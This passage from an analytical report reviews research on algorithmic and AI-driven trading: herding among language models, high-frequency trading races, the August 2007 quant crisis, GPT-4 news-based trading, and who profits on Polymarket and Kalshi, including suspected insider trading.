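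The results also become outdated quickly. Hansen and Lee tested models from 2024 and early 2025, and small details could mislead some of them. When good clues were red and bad ones green, Claude 3.5 traded the wrong way every time, while the newer Claude 3.7 was unaffected. In the song experiment, more capable models generally herded less, and GPT-5 came close to the human level. But in the game with two sides, frontier models crowded together more than weaker ones, so greater capability doesn't reduce every kind of similarity.

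None of these experiments reproduces a crisis. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) points out that nobody has tested whether AI agents become more likely to copy each other when markets are under stress, which is when copying would do the most damage. The survey of AI trading agents found no study that applied standard measures of herding to AI agents in live markets. Such studies should become easier, because the American broker Robinhood announced in May 2026 that customers could connect their own AI agents to their accounts, and its records could show how often those agents make the same trades. To tell copying from a shared interpretation of the news, researchers would also need to know which models the agents run and what they had read.

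## What algorithmic trading did to prices and to slower traders

Stock and currency markets have the longest record of machines taking over work on public information. Algorithmic trading, in which computers monitor the market and manage orders, began in American shares in the late 1990s. The programs reacted to prices, order books and announcements far faster than people could. AI forecasters do more than this, but we can see in these markets what happened to prices and slower traders when many firms automated the same work.

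### Cheaper trading on the New York Stock Exchange

Trading became cheaper as programs spread, but much else changed in the same years, so the timing alone is weak evidence that the programs were the cause. *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2008) used a change at the New York Stock Exchange to isolate their effect. Until early 2003, the exchange's appointed market makers, called specialists, published the best available prices by hand. The exchange then began to publish them automatically whenever its order book changed, which gave programs much quicker feedback. It switched stocks over in batches, so the researchers could compare stocks that had switched with those that had not.

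Hendershott and his co-authors studied 1,082 stocks from December 2002 to July 2003. They couldn't see which orders came from programs, so they counted electronic messages (orders, cancellations and trade reports). Message counts rose by about half in the most active fifth of stocks.

For the largest fifth of companies, the switch reduced the gap between the price a trader got and the midpoint of the posted prices by 0.17 basis points (hundredths of one per cent). This saved 17 cents on a $10,000 trade, which cost about $3.62 on average. The smallest companies showed no reliable effect, but most of them switched last, which left few stocks to compare them with.

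The saving came from lower adverse selection. Programs could revise their offers as soon as other prices moved, so fewer offers were out of date when someone accepted them. In Glosten and Milgrom's model, fast traders force a slow market maker to widen its spread, but here the traders posting offers got faster too, and the spread narrowed.

They also kept some of the benefit, as their revenue per trade rose. Hendershott and his co-authors had expected competition to reduce this revenue, and they suggest that few firms at first had programs good enough to compete. Specialists' share of trading in the largest stocks fell, so the gains probably went to other firms.

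These figures come from a draft of a paper that the *Journal of Finance* published in 2011. They measure one step in automation, and trading programs have changed a lot since 2003.

### Prices that adjust within seconds

High-frequency traders are firms whose programs trade very often and hold positions only briefly. *High Frequency Trading and Price Discovery* (Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan, 2013) studied 26 such firms, using Nasdaq's records of trades in 120 stocks in 2008 and 2009. The firms accounted for 42% of trading in the large stocks and 18% in the small ones.

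To find out whether this trading made prices more accurate, they split each price into two parts:

price = lasting value + temporary error

Suppose a pension fund sells a large block of shares and pushes the price from $50.00 to $49.95, although nothing has happened to the company. The five-cent drop is a temporary error, and a trader who buys at $49.95 helps to correct it. If the price fell instead because the company had just lost a contract, the drop reflects a lasting change in value, and the same purchase is a mistake.

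The 26 firms tended to buy before lasting price rises and to trade against temporary pricing errors, even on the most volatile days. When they unexpectedly bought $10,000 more of a large stock than they sold, the lasting part of its price rose by 0.21 basis points, or about a fifth of a cent on a $100 share.

The direction of their trading predicted price changes for only about two seconds, or three to four counting only trades in which they accepted someone else's offer. Some of their information came from economic announcements and from imbalances between buy and sell orders, which other traders could also see. A price that is right three seconds sooner is of little use to a long-term investor, but whoever posted the old price loses money.

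Brogaard and his co-authors acknowledge that the firms impose this cost on other traders, and that nobody knows how those traders would have behaved without the firms. Their data end before the "flash crash" of May 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. The published 2014 version reached the same overall conclusions.

More recent evidence suggests that prices still react very quickly to company news. *Warp Speed Price Moves* (Christensen, Timmermann and Veliyev, 2024) examines trading after the official close, when most American companies announce their earnings. The announcements almost always made the company's share price jump. They also made jumps more likely in other companies' shares and in the market as a whole, so traders were quickly working out what one company's results meant for others.

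### Less information before earnings announcements

A price jump after an announcement shows that traders understood the news quickly, but also that the price did not already fully reflect it. Suppose a company's results will eventually raise its share price by 10%. If investors' research pushes the price up by 6% beforehand, the announcement adds 4%. If they do less research, the price may rise by only 3% beforehand and jump by 7% on the day.

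Weller (2018), in *Does Algorithmic Trading Reduce Information Acquisition?*, studied 54,879 US stock-quarters (one stock in one quarter). With each standard deviation increase in algorithmic trading, prices before earnings announcements contained 9% to 13% less information. The shortfall appeared up to a month before the announcement.

This is compatible with the gains in speed, because trading programs can improve the use of known facts and still make it less profitable to look for new ones. Hendershott and Brogaard measured how cheaply and quickly markets used information that was already available, while Weller measured how much information investors had found before a company published it.

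For example, an investor spends $50,000 on research and learns that a share is worth $1 more than its price. Buying 100,000 shares over several days pushes the price up, so the investor pays an average of 30 cents above the starting price. The profit is 70 cents a share, or $70,000, which covers the cost of the research. If trading programs detect the steady buying and buy first, the investor may pay an average of 60 cents above the starting price. The profit falls to $40,000, so the research isn't worth doing. Without it, the price stays $1 too low until the company reports, and then the programs correct it almost instantly.

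There is some evidence that programs can anticipate other people's orders in this way. Brogaard and his co-authors describe a study by Hirschey (2013), in which high-frequency traders' purchases in one second predicted other traders' purchases soon afterwards. But the programs could also have been reacting to the same news as the other traders, slightly sooner.

A randomised experiment supports Weller's conclusion. The US Securities and Exchange Commission raised the minimum step between prices for a randomly chosen group of stocks. *Tick Size Tolls* (Lee and Watts, 2020) found that algorithmic trading in those stocks declined. Before earnings announcements, visits to the companies' official filings increased and share prices became better predictors of the coming results. The market then reacted less to the announcements. Prices also moved less in step with the market index, as one would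 expect if investors were trading more on facts about each company.

However, the regulator randomised the price step, not algorithmic trading itself. A larger step also changes everyone's trading costs, which could affect how much research investors do. But Weller found the same relationship in ordinary trading, so investors probably read more filings at least partly because the programs retreated.

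### Races for out-of-date offers

In Kyle's model, traders with identical information submit their orders together and compete away their profits, but real exchanges process orders one at a time. If ten firms see the same news and one offer is out of date, the first firm to reach it makes the whole profit. More competitors lower each firm's chance of being first but not the size of that profit.

Ordinary market data record only the winner of such a race, because the losers' failed orders leave no trace in the order book. For *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) obtained the missing messages from the London Stock Exchange for nine weeks in autumn 2015. These include attempts to accept an offer that was already gone and to cancel one that someone had already accepted.

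The study found about 537 races a day, or roughly one a minute, in each of the FTSE 100 stocks, Britain's largest. The winner's most common margin over the first loser was five to ten millionths of a second. An average race was worth about £2, but races made up 22% of trading in these stocks.

Six firms won 82% of the races. They made about 80% of the trades against out-of-date offers but had posted only 42% of those offers, so money flowed from slower traders to the fastest few.

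Investors who never race also pay for the races, through wider spreads. Aquilina and his co-authors put this cost at about 0.5 basis points of the value traded outside the races, or 50p on a £10,000 trade. They estimate that eliminating the races would make trading 17% cheaper. Extending their estimates to stock markets worldwide would make the races worth about $5 billion a year, assuming that nine weeks in London are representative of other places and times.

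One way to eliminate them is to collect orders for a short interval and fill them together at a single price. Firms with the same news would then have to compete by offering better prices, much as they do in Kyle's model. Aquilina and his co-authors consider electronic markets a clear improvement overall on human trading floors, but note that most of the fall in trading costs seems to have come by the mid-2000s. Spending on speed continued long after that.

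### Did the programs trade alike?

Traders rarely disclose their strategies, but some can be inferred from who trades with whom. Two programs with the same strategy try to buy at the same moment, so neither sells to the other. Chaboud, Chiquoine and colleagues (2012), in *Rise of the Machines*, used this idea to test how similar trading programs were on EBS, the main electronic market for trading between banks in euros, dollars and yen. EBS recorded whether a person or a computer placed each order.

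Write HC for the volume of trades in which a human posted the offer and a computer accepted it, and name the other combinations in the same way. The test uses the ratio

R = (HC / CC) ÷ (HH / CH)

If traders meet at random, R equals 1. Suppose computers post 30% of the offers and accept 30% of them. Out of 100 trades, random matching gives 49 between humans, 9 between computers and 21 of each mixed kind, so R = (21/9) ÷ (49/21) = 1. If only 3 trades are between computers and the 30% shares stay the same, 27 are of each mixed kind and 43 are between humans, which raises R to 5.7.

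In all three currency pairs, R was above 1 on more than 95% of the days that Chaboud and his co-authors could measure between 2003 and 2007. They conclude that the programs' strategies were less varied than people's. R could also rise if programs withdrew their offers before other programs could accept them, so it can't be converted directly into a correlation between the programs' errors.

The programs behaved most alike in the euro–yen market, where their similarity seems to have made prices more accurate. A trader can sometimes profit by changing dollars into euros, euros into yen and yen back into dollars. In 2003 and 2004, this round trip would have earned at least one basis point during about 0.5% of the seconds in the busiest trading hours. By 2007, when computers took part in about 80% of euro–yen trading, that share had fallen to 0.03%.

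Other changes could explain part of that fall, but a minute-by-minute analysis that adjusted for trading volume and volatility also found that algorithmic trading reduced these opportunities. They were rarer still when the programs behaved more alike, since all the programs were making the same correct calculation.

Not every measure improved when trading programs behaved more alike. Short-term price movements became slightly more predictable from earlier ones, which is a sign of less accurate prices, but this could have been due to chance. The version published in 2014 concludes that the correlation between programs did not seem to harm the market, "at least not on average".

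Average results can hide what happened on a single bad day. On 16 August 2007, the most volatile day in the sample, the yen rose sharply against the dollar at around 6 a.m. and again at noon, New York time. Both times, computers as a group were buying yen aggressively, mostly from people. Human traders who accepted offers bought and sold in almost equal amounts. After noon, people began to buy dollars and partly reversed the move.

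In 2007, many investors who had borrowed yen cheaply to invest in other currencies were rushing to repay their loans. The same kind of rush had happened in October 1998, before EBS allowed trading programs, when the yen rose by more than 7% in a single day. The programs may have sped up the 2007 move, but they weren't necessary for it.

### Crowding and forced selling in August 2007

The week before, a larger episode had hit hedge funds that chose shares by computer. *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) reconstructed it by simulating a simple strategy. Each day, the strategy buys shares that did worse than average the day before and short-sells those that did better (borrows and sells them, hoping to buy them back for less). It puts the same amount of money into each side, so it should make or lose little when the whole market moves.

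The trouble had been building for years as more money went into strategies like this and their returns fell. Before trading costs, the simulated strategy earned an average of 1.38% a day in 1995, 0.57% in 1998 and 0.15% in 2006. Funds could keep up their returns by borrowing. A fund with total positions of twice its capital in 1998 needed nearly eight times its capital in 2006 to earn the same return.

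Such borrowing makes it hard for a fund to keep its positions through a loss. Suppose a fund has $100 million of capital, owns $400 million of shares and has sold another $400 million short. If the shares it owns fall by 1.5% and the shares it has shorted rise by 1.5%, it loses $12 million. Its positions still total $800 million, but its capital is now $88 million. To get back to eight times its capital, it has to close $96 million of positions by selling shares that have just fallen and buying back shares that have just risen.

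In June and July 2007, several funds lost heavily on investments linked to risky American mortgages. Khandani and Lo think at least one large fund or bank trading desk then needed cash or wanted to reduce its risk, so it closed a portfolio of shares, which it could sell quickly. Its trades moved prices against every fund with similar positions. Some of those funds then cut their own positions, which moved prices further.

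The simulation shows the losses building up and then reversing:

| August 2007 | Return without extra borrowing | Return with positions of eight times capital |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 6 | 0.50% | 2.01% |
| Tuesday 7 | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| Wednesday 8 | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| Thursday 9 | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| Friday 10 | 5.92% | 23.67% |
| Sum for the week | −0.43% | −1.72% |

The American stock market rose on the Tuesday and Wednesday, so a general crash can't explain the first losses. The reversal on Friday suggests that the selling itself had moved the prices, rather than any change in the companies' prospects. According to news reports, real funds had lost between 5% and 30% for the month by the following week.

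Khandani and Lo call their account tentative because they had no access to the funds' own records. Khandani and Lo (2011) later used records of individual trades to date the start more precisely. Their simulations suggested a brief round of selling on 1 August, from 10:45 to 11:30 a.m., and a longer one on 6 August, from the opening until 1 p.m. From 8 August, firms that normally acted as market makers also withdrew some of their money, which left fewer traders to absorb the selling.

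They found the same strategy almost unaffected in August 1998, when Russia defaulted on its debt and the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly collapsed. By 2007, more money was invested in such strategies, with more borrowing, and more firms traded both shares and mortgage assets, so losses on mortgages could force sales of unrelated shares.

### What the recovery shows

Most of the price changes reversed within the week, which is evidence against the idea that similar programs will push prices far from their proper values and leave them there. Traders with spare money had good reason to buy shares that had fallen because of forced selling.

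The funds that had to sell did not recover when prices did. In the simulation, a fund that kept its positions lost 1.7% over the week. A fund with the same strategy that halved its positions on Thursday evening would have made only half of Friday's gain and finished about 13.6% down.

Khandani and Lo thought the growth of these strategies had helped calm the stock market in earlier years, since buying shares that have fallen and selling shares that have risen dampens price swings. They expected volatility to rise when money left the strategies, and noted that it had already risen in the months before November 2007. The financial crisis followed, so later volatility can't show whether they were right.

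August 2007 therefore supports a narrower claim about fragility, that similar positions became dangerous when the funds had borrowed heavily and some of them had to sell at once. The funds' models did not all have to be wrong, because a forecast that later proved correct could not have saved a fund whose lenders demanded repayment before then.

A quick recovery also helps people less when they use the price as a forecast. If forced selling lowers a contract from 80 cents to 60 on the day a government makes a decision, a recovery the next day comes too late to inform it.

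### Trading on the news with language models

Language models can extend automated trading from numbers to text. Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023), in *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4 and other models whether news headlines were good, bad or neutral for a company's share price. The October 2025 revision uses headlines about 4,123 American companies from October 2021 to May 2024, after GPT-4's training data ended.

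On about 90% of days, the shares GPT-4 favoured did better in the market's first reaction than those it rated poorly. Traders could not have profited from this first reaction because prices moved before they could act, but prices then tended to keep moving in the same direction for a day or two. Buying the shares with good news and short-selling those with bad news earned an average of 0.34% a day before trading costs. The effects were strongest in small companies and after bad news.

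If the strategy replaces all its positions every day, it has to open and close both the purchases and the short sales, which takes four trades for each dollar bought and matching dollar sold short. At an average of 8.5 basis points per trade, trading costs would use up the whole 0.34%. Lopez-Lira and Tang accept that only traders with very low costs, such as market makers, could profit.

Prices reacted fully to earnings reports and clinical trial results, so GPT-4's reading of them was of little use afterwards. But until at least 2024, prices reacted too slowly to presentations at specialist conferences and to news that insiders had traded their company's shares. This information was public but harder to interpret.

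The strategy's performance fell over the period. The usual measure is the Sharpe ratio, the average return divided by its standard deviation and scaled up to a year:

| Period | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|
| October–December 2021 | 6.54 |
| 2022 | 3.68 |
| 2023 | 2.33 |
| January–May 2024 | 1.22 |

Lopez-Lira and Tang read this as "suggestive" evidence that investors were adopting language models and removing the delays in prices. The timing fits only partly, because more than half of the fall came between late 2021 and 2022, and OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until the end of November 2022. Some funds already used earlier language models, but mass adoption can't explain that first drop. The 2021 figure also covers only three months, and a high ratio over such a short period may be largely luck.

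Such a fall would not be unusual, however. The average daily return of Khandani and Lo's strategy fell by about nine-tenths between 1995 and 2007 as money and better technology arrived. If language models are now reducing the returns from news-based trading in the same way, they are doing it much faster.

Hedge funds that adopt generative AI still seem to do better than the rest. Galanis cites a 2026 study by Sheng and colleagues in which adopters earned annual returns 2–4% higher than other funds, after adjusting for the kinds of risk they took. Successful funds may adopt new tools sooner, so some of the difference could have existed without AI.

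This is consistent with the falling Sharpe ratios. A fund can use language models for much more than sorting headlines, and it can beat funds without them even while its own profits shrink. Shimao's model predicts such a pattern because an upgrade loses some, but not all, of its value once rivals have it. A fund's lead over those without AI would disappear if they all adopted it.

### How far the comparison reaches

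The trading programs of 2010 compared prices, watched orders or applied rules that their makers had tested on thousands of earlier trades. Unlike those programs, an AI forecaster may have to judge a one-off event, such as whether a particular court will hear a particular case, which will have only one outcome.

This makes a shared mistake harder to detect. When the exchange rates between the euro, dollar and yen are inconsistent, identical trading programs can find the error by arithmetic and remove it by trading. But if identical AI forecasters all give the court case a 70% chance, nobody can prove before the ruling that the figure is too high. The success of similar programs in currency markets is therefore weak evidence that similar AI forecasters would do as well.

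People also had an advantage over the older programs that they may not have over AI forecasters. Chaboud and his co-authors found that trades started by people explained more of the movement in exchange rates than trades started by computers, and concluded that humans were still the better-informed traders. Some of that advantage may have come from private information, but some probably came from good judgment about public events, which programs of that time lacked.

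AI forecasters could weaken or strengthen the effect Weller found. The programs he studied reacted to other people's research but did little of their own. An AI forecaster can read a supplier's accounts or a regulator's files weeks before an earnings announcement, and trading on what it finds would put more information into the price beforehand. But it could also recognise an informed investor's buying faster than the older programs did, making it even less profitable to find out things that aren't in any document.

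The danger of forced selling depends more on how traders pay for their positions than on how they forecast. If buyers on a prediction market pay for their contracts in full, a fall in price can't by itself make a lender demand repayment. But a hedge fund that borrows to buy the shares its AI forecaster recommends may have to sell them when the price falls, and if other funds use the same forecaster, it may have to sell at the same time as they do.

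## Who profits on prediction markets where bots trade

Polymarket records every trade on a public blockchain, with the price, the amount and the account on each side. Researchers can follow an account through thousands of trades and work out where its profits came from, which ordinary stock exchange data rarely allow. This makes Polymarket one of the best places to study which advantages earn money when people and bots trade together.

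### A few accounts take most of the profit

*Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?*, by Akey, Grégoire and colleagues, covers 588 million Polymarket trades worth $67 billion. The top 1% of profitable users took 76.5% of the profits. Charles Martineau, one of the researchers, said in an article carried by The Edge Singapore that around 69% of traders had lost money.

Concentration like this doesn't prove that the winners are skilled. If 1,000 people bet on coin tosses, ten of them staking $10,000 each and the rest $10, about half of each group wins, so five of the 500 winners take 91% of the profits.

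Akey and colleagues found that successful traders posted offers and waited, while unsuccessful ones accepted other people's offers. Edelstein (2026), writing in *Study* about an earlier version of the paper, reports that posting offers lowered the chance of losing money by nearly 36 percentage points. Part of that difference may be because careful traders are more likely to post offers. Bürgi and colleagues found that on Kalshi, even traders who posted offers lost money on average, though less than those who accepted them.

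Market makers are the most exposed to adverse selection. *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* finds that informed trading moves prices more in Kalshi's single-name markets than in its broad-based ones, but market makers still earn twice as much per contract in the single-name markets. They can earn more there because other traders buy too many Yes contracts in markets that mostly settle as No.

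For example, a market maker sells 100 Yes contracts at 12 cents each across many markets. Ordinary buyers take 98 of them, and 8% of these pay out. Insiders take the other two, and both pay out. The market maker collects $12 and pays out $9.84 on average, so it profits despite losing to the insiders. If AI advice persuaded ordinary buyers to stop overpaying, the market maker would have to cover its losses to insiders another way, such as by widening its spread.

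### Separating skill from luck

Gomez-Cram, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction Market Accuracy*, looked for skill among 1.72 million Polymarket accounts, which traded $13.76 billion from 2023 to 2025. As Nechepurenko (2026) explains in *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill*, Gomez-Cram's team kept the market, size, price and time of each account's trades but randomly chose whether the account had bought or sold. They reversed either all or none of an account's trades on the same event, because those trades were usually parts of one bet. They repeated this 10,000 times and called an account a skilled winner if its real profit beat at least 95% of the random versions.

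If an account makes equal bets on ten events at 50 cents each and wins nine, it counts as skilled, because choosing sides at random would do at least as well only 1.1% of the time. If it wins seven, it doesn't count, because choosing at random would do at least as well 17% of the time. An account that bets on only one event can never count as skilled, however much it makes, because a random choice would pick the same side half the time.

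The test classified 3.14% of accounts as skilled winners and another 29% as lucky winners, whose profits could have come from chance. Skilled winners and market makers together took just over 30% of the gains, and lucky winners took nearly all the rest. According to crypto.news, 12% of the top earners were in the skilled group, and about 60% of the lucky winners lost money on another sample of events.

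The 3.14% is weak evidence of skill by itself, since up to 5% of accounts with no skill could pass such a test by luck. Gomez-Cram and colleagues found better evidence when they retested accounts on a different set of events, where 44% of those first classified as skilled passed again. Skilled winners' trades also predicted the next price changes and the final outcomes, so the researchers attribute the accuracy of prices mostly to this small group.

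However, an account can pass the test through habit rather than skill. Suppose an account always buys the favourite at a fair price of 95 cents, in 20 separate events. It has a 36% chance of winning all 20 bets. If it does, almost no random version of its history would do as well, so it would pass the test. The same habit would give it a 36% chance of passing again on the next 20 events. Some of the 44% may therefore be people who habitually buy favourites.

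Nechepurenko, who developed a different method of detecting informed trading, objects that the skilled group mixes very different kinds of trader. Sports, politics and crypto make up about 90% of Polymarket's volume. A person who reads basketball injury news quickly, a journalist with good contacts and an official with state secrets could all be classed as skilled.

### Knowing whether and knowing when

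Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *Whether Is Not When*, ran a similar test on geopolitical markets alone. Polymarket often lists the same question with several deadlines, which let them split the profit on 9.3 million trades into a part from judging whether an event would happen and a part from judging when.

A week before the United States struck Iran on 28 February 2026, a contract on a strike by that day cost $0.20, and one on a strike by 31 December cost $0.75. Traders therefore thought that if a strike came by the end of the year, the chance of it coming by 28 February was 0.20/0.75, or 27%. If π is the price of the contract with the last deadline and G is this 27%, the profit on one of the earlier contracts is

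G(Y − π) + Y(y − G)

where Y is 1 if the event happens by the last deadline, y is 1 if it happens by the earlier one, and both are otherwise 0. For someone who bought the February contract, the first term is 0.27 × 0.25, or about 7 cents, and the second is 73 cents. Nearly all of the 80-cent profit came from getting the date right.

Fan and colleagues tested 71,133 accounts for skill at judging whether events would happen. At the 5% significance level, 5.0% passed, which is the share expected if no account had skill. A small share of accounts did have skill at timing. Among accounts that had traded on at least ten questions, they estimate that 7–11% had this skill, while under 2% had skill at judging whether events would happen. Accounts with significant timing profits were large, and they posted the offer in 62% of their trading by volume, compared with 36% for other accounts.

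These results make the platform-wide 3.14% harder to apply to geopolitics. They also suggest that an AI forecaster won't earn much in these markets just by matching experienced people at judging whether something will happen, because the price already reflects most of that judgment.

### Being right at the wrong price

Joshua Della Vedova of the University of San Diego split the returns on 222 million trades into two parts. *Prediction Versus Execution* (LeCompte, 2026) describes these as picking the winning side and getting a good price for it. According to Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?*, he found that ordinary traders picked the winning side 51.3% of the time but lost money, while automated traders picked it about half the time and made $133 million.

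For example, someone who wins 51.3% of the time but pays 53 cents on average loses 1.7 cents per contract, while a bot that wins 50% of the time and pays 48 cents makes 2 cents.

Traders can easily get a high success rate by buying favourites, so the 51.3% figure doesn't show that people forecast better than bots. Della Vedova found that the more accurate traders usually bought after the news had moved the price. They were right about the event, but their forecasts were no better than the price they paid.

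A Bloomberg analysis of every wallet active since the start of 2025, reposted in MyToken's *The House Always Wins*, found that a tiny group of apparent bots took most of the profits, while everyone else lost $131 million in total. Over 100,000 accounts lost at least $1,000, almost twice as many as gained that much. Most bots lost money too, according to The Edge Singapore, so automation alone is not enough to make a profit.

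### Fast bots that don't forecast events

Some of the busiest bots rely on speed and hardly any judgment, and they don't forecast events such as elections or wars. For example, Polymarket sells contracts on whether the price of bitcoin will be higher at the end of a five-minute period than at the start. A bot can watch bitcoin's price on the large exchanges and buy contracts before slower traders update their offers, similar to the races on the London Stock Exchange.

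A few traders may also have influenced the results they bet on. These contracts settle on an average of bitcoin prices from major exchanges. According to Unchained, a working paper by David Dai and Ruizhe Jia suggests that a small group made $8.2 million by pushing the price on the exchange Binance in the last seconds before settlement.

Other bots look for prices that contradict each other. If one of three candidates must win and their Yes contracts cost 30, 32 and 35 cents, buying all three costs 97 cents and guarantees $1. DL News reports that traders made $40 million in a year from mispricings on Polymarket, and that the biggest accounts among them appeared to be bots.

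Someone who knows more about an election may lose money to these programs by leaving an offer posted when news arrives, even though they aren't competing for the same profit.

### Language models trading with real money

*Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six language models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and two versions of Grok, $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi from 12 January to 9 March 2026. Every 15 to 45 minutes, each model received the latest prices, could search the web and decided what to buy or sell. All six finished with losses, ranging from 16.0% to 30.8%.

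From 9 February, the models also traded on Polymarket with real money. Zhang and colleagues report average losses over the following month of 22.6% on Kalshi and 1.1% on Polymarket. The Kalshi figure is hard to reconcile with their other results, which put the average loss since January at 13.8% on 14 February and 24.0% on 9 March. Those figures imply a loss of about 12% over the 23 days between those dates.

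The smaller loss on Polymarket isn't good evidence of better forecasting, because the models made only 481 trades there and one model made none. Grok 4.20 was right on 71.4% of its settled positions there and still lost 1.85%.

On Kalshi, the experiment mostly tested betting on the weather, which accounted for 71–97% of each model's settled positions. The rules only allowed the models to accept existing offers, so they paid the spread every time and could not earn anything by posting their own. They closed most positions early, which meant paying the spread again. They were also simple agents that used none of the forecasting procedures of the best tournament entrants.

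Related bets added to the risk. Grok 4.20 was 15.5% ahead on 6 February, after 17 days of correct predictions. Five days later, its account fell by 9% in one afternoon when several related positions settled against it. A 17-day run of correct predictions is weaker evidence of skill if many of the bets depend on the same weather.

A later group of models traded for three days in March with simulated money. On Polymarket, Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 6.0% and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 10.1%. Three days is too short to learn anything from the difference. Simulated orders also always go through, while real orders need someone to take the other side.

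At the other extreme, a founder told Alexander that his system had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi. This self-reported result doesn't show how often such systems succeed, because people whose systems lost money have less reason to talk about it. It is also compatible with the losses in Prediction Arena, because a system that finds neglected markets or posts its own offers can use advantages that those models lacked on Kalshi.

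### Suspected insiders

Someone with inside information may trade only once, so a test of repeated success will miss them. Gomez-Cram and colleagues therefore used a separate rule to look for insiders. They flagged accounts that opened in the week before an event, traded only on that event and stopped after it was settled. Each account also had to trade at least $1,000 and profit by at least $1,000.

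The rule flagged 1,950 accounts. Their average profit was about $15,000, and the median about $2,800. Together they made roughly $29 million, equal to 0.2% of the trading in the sample. According to Digital Today, the flagged accounts moved prices 7 to 12 times as much per dollar as skilled traders did.

Secret knowledge could explain that, but so could the way the rule selects accounts. It includes newcomers who made a profit and excludes those who made similar bets and lost. If 1,000 newcomers each bet $1,000 at 50 cents on a close election and half of them won, the rule could flag 500 lucky people. Even if all of them had guessed, their trades would seem to predict the outcome, and often the price changes before it.

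Nechepurenko adds that the flagged accounts may include bots built for one event, people collecting sign-up rewards, and traders who open a new account each time for privacy. The rule also misses any insider who uses an old account. The true number of insiders could therefore be higher or lower than 1,950.

The best-documented case involves a secret American operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. Three new accounts made a total of $626,484 by betting that Maduro would lose power by the end of January. One of them, opened on 27 December, traded about $34,000 and made $409,882. If it held all its contracts until they paid out, it bought them for an average of about 8 cents each.

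In April, federal prosecutors charged Gannon Van Dyke, an Army Special Forces sergeant who had helped plan the operation, with using classified information to make about $409,881 on Polymarket. It was the first US federal indictment for insider trading on a prediction market. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates such contracts, says the alleged trades took place between 27 December and 2 January. Nechepurenko notes that the account's profit matches Van Dyke's alleged profit almost to the dollar, but nobody has published proof that the account was his. The charges were still unproven when Nechepurenko wrote in May 2026.

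Gomez-Cram and colleagues' skill test had classified all three accounts as lucky winners, so some of the 69% of gains that went to this group may have come from private information.

### Are military markets full of insiders?

The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) looked at bets on unlikely outcomes in all of Polymarket's settled markets. In military markets, 52% of these longshots won, although their prices implied that at most 35% would. On Kalshi, by contrast, buyers of the cheapest contracts usually do much worse than the price implies.

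The gap is suspicious, but it doesn't show how many of the winners were insiders, because bets on the same event win or lose together. The strike on Iran in February 2026 settled 18 contracts as Yes at once. A few surprising attacks could therefore turn thousands of longshot bets into winners, including bets by people who had only read news about troop movements. Counting each attack once would be fairer, though the sample would be much smaller.

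Joshua Mitts and Moran Ofir searched more broadly, scoring accounts on five signs of informed trading, including unusually large bets, good timing and profit (*From Iran to Taylor Swift*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance). Nechepurenko reports that their method gave an estimate of $143 million in abnormal profits. Since profit is one of the five signs, lucky traders probably account for part of that sum.

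Akey and colleagues think insider trading is unlikely to account for the largest winners on Polymarket, who do well by posting offers.

### Following other people's trades

The blockchain is public, so anyone can see an insider's purchase soon after it happens. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective points out that fast traders can spot possible insider activity and exploit it. Their purchases would make the price reflect the insider's information sooner and leave the insider less to gain. Insiders can make their trades harder to spot by using new accounts with no history, though a large bet from a new account may attract attention.

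Copying accounts with good records is easier to automate than recognising insiders. Jia and Sun (2027), in *Beyond Profit Rankings*, tested whether followers can make money this way. In October 2026, their program copied some of these accounts' trades with $1 bets, within five minutes and at no more than 5 cents above the original price. It made 20 real purchases and lost $3.04.

In 13 of the 20 cases, the program paid more than the account it was copying. The median difference was one cent, which is a lot when the original trader's edge may be only two or three cents.

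The same researchers ran a larger test with simulated money, which made a profit of 44 units on 283 purchases. One bet on the cryptocurrency ether earned 56 units, so the rest lost 12 overall. Twenty real trades and a simulated profit that depended on one lucky bet are too little evidence to show whether copying is profitable, but they give no reason to expect an easy profit.

Fan and colleagues tried to predict whether a geopolitical event would happen within one or three days, first from prices alone and then with data on who had been buying during the previous 24 hours. New accounts and very large ones bought slightly more before events, but knowing this hardly improved the predictions, probably because the price had already moved by the time anyone could count their purchases. The buyer data may still help in single cases such as the Maduro contract.

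### What lawful private knowledge could earn

Most private knowledge is unpublished rather than secret or stolen. A resident may have attended a planning hearing that no newspaper covered, a nurse may have noticed that a ward is filling up, and a researcher may have called 30 shops. AI forecasters that rely on published material can't find such facts until someone publishes them.

Suppose the market puts the chance that a town will approve a new stadium at 40%, and AI forecasters agree. A resident who spent ten hours at hearings thinks it is 55%. If buying 2,000 contracts pushes the price from 40 to 48 cents, the resident pays 44 cents on average and expects to make 2,000 × (0.55 − 0.44) = $220 before fees, or $22 an hour. By the resident's own estimate, there is also a 45% chance of losing the $880 stake. Someone who knew the town would approve would make $1,120 on the same trade.

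A market ten times deeper would raise the resident's expected profit to $2,200. But traders put most of their money elsewhere. Sports, politics and crypto account for 92% of Polymarket's volume, according to *Market Attention and Information Quality in On-Chain Prediction Markets* (Mancino, Sevim and colleagues, 2026). Someone with local or professional knowledge may find no market on the question they know about, or one too small for the profit to justify the effort.

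The account studies can't measure how much people earn from such knowledge, because the blockchain doesn't record how a trader learned something. The nurse, the insider and the person who read public data more carefully all leave the same kind of record. A researcher could estimate this better by recruiting people with relevant local or professional knowledge, recording what they know before they trade, and comparing their profits with an AI forecaster's on the same questions.

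The law also limits what information people can trade on. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Prediction Markets Need Informed Traders* describes a Google engineer who made more than $1 million by trading on confidential company data about searches, obtained through work. As the post's title suggests, a ban that scared off everyone with special knowledge would also make prices less accurate.

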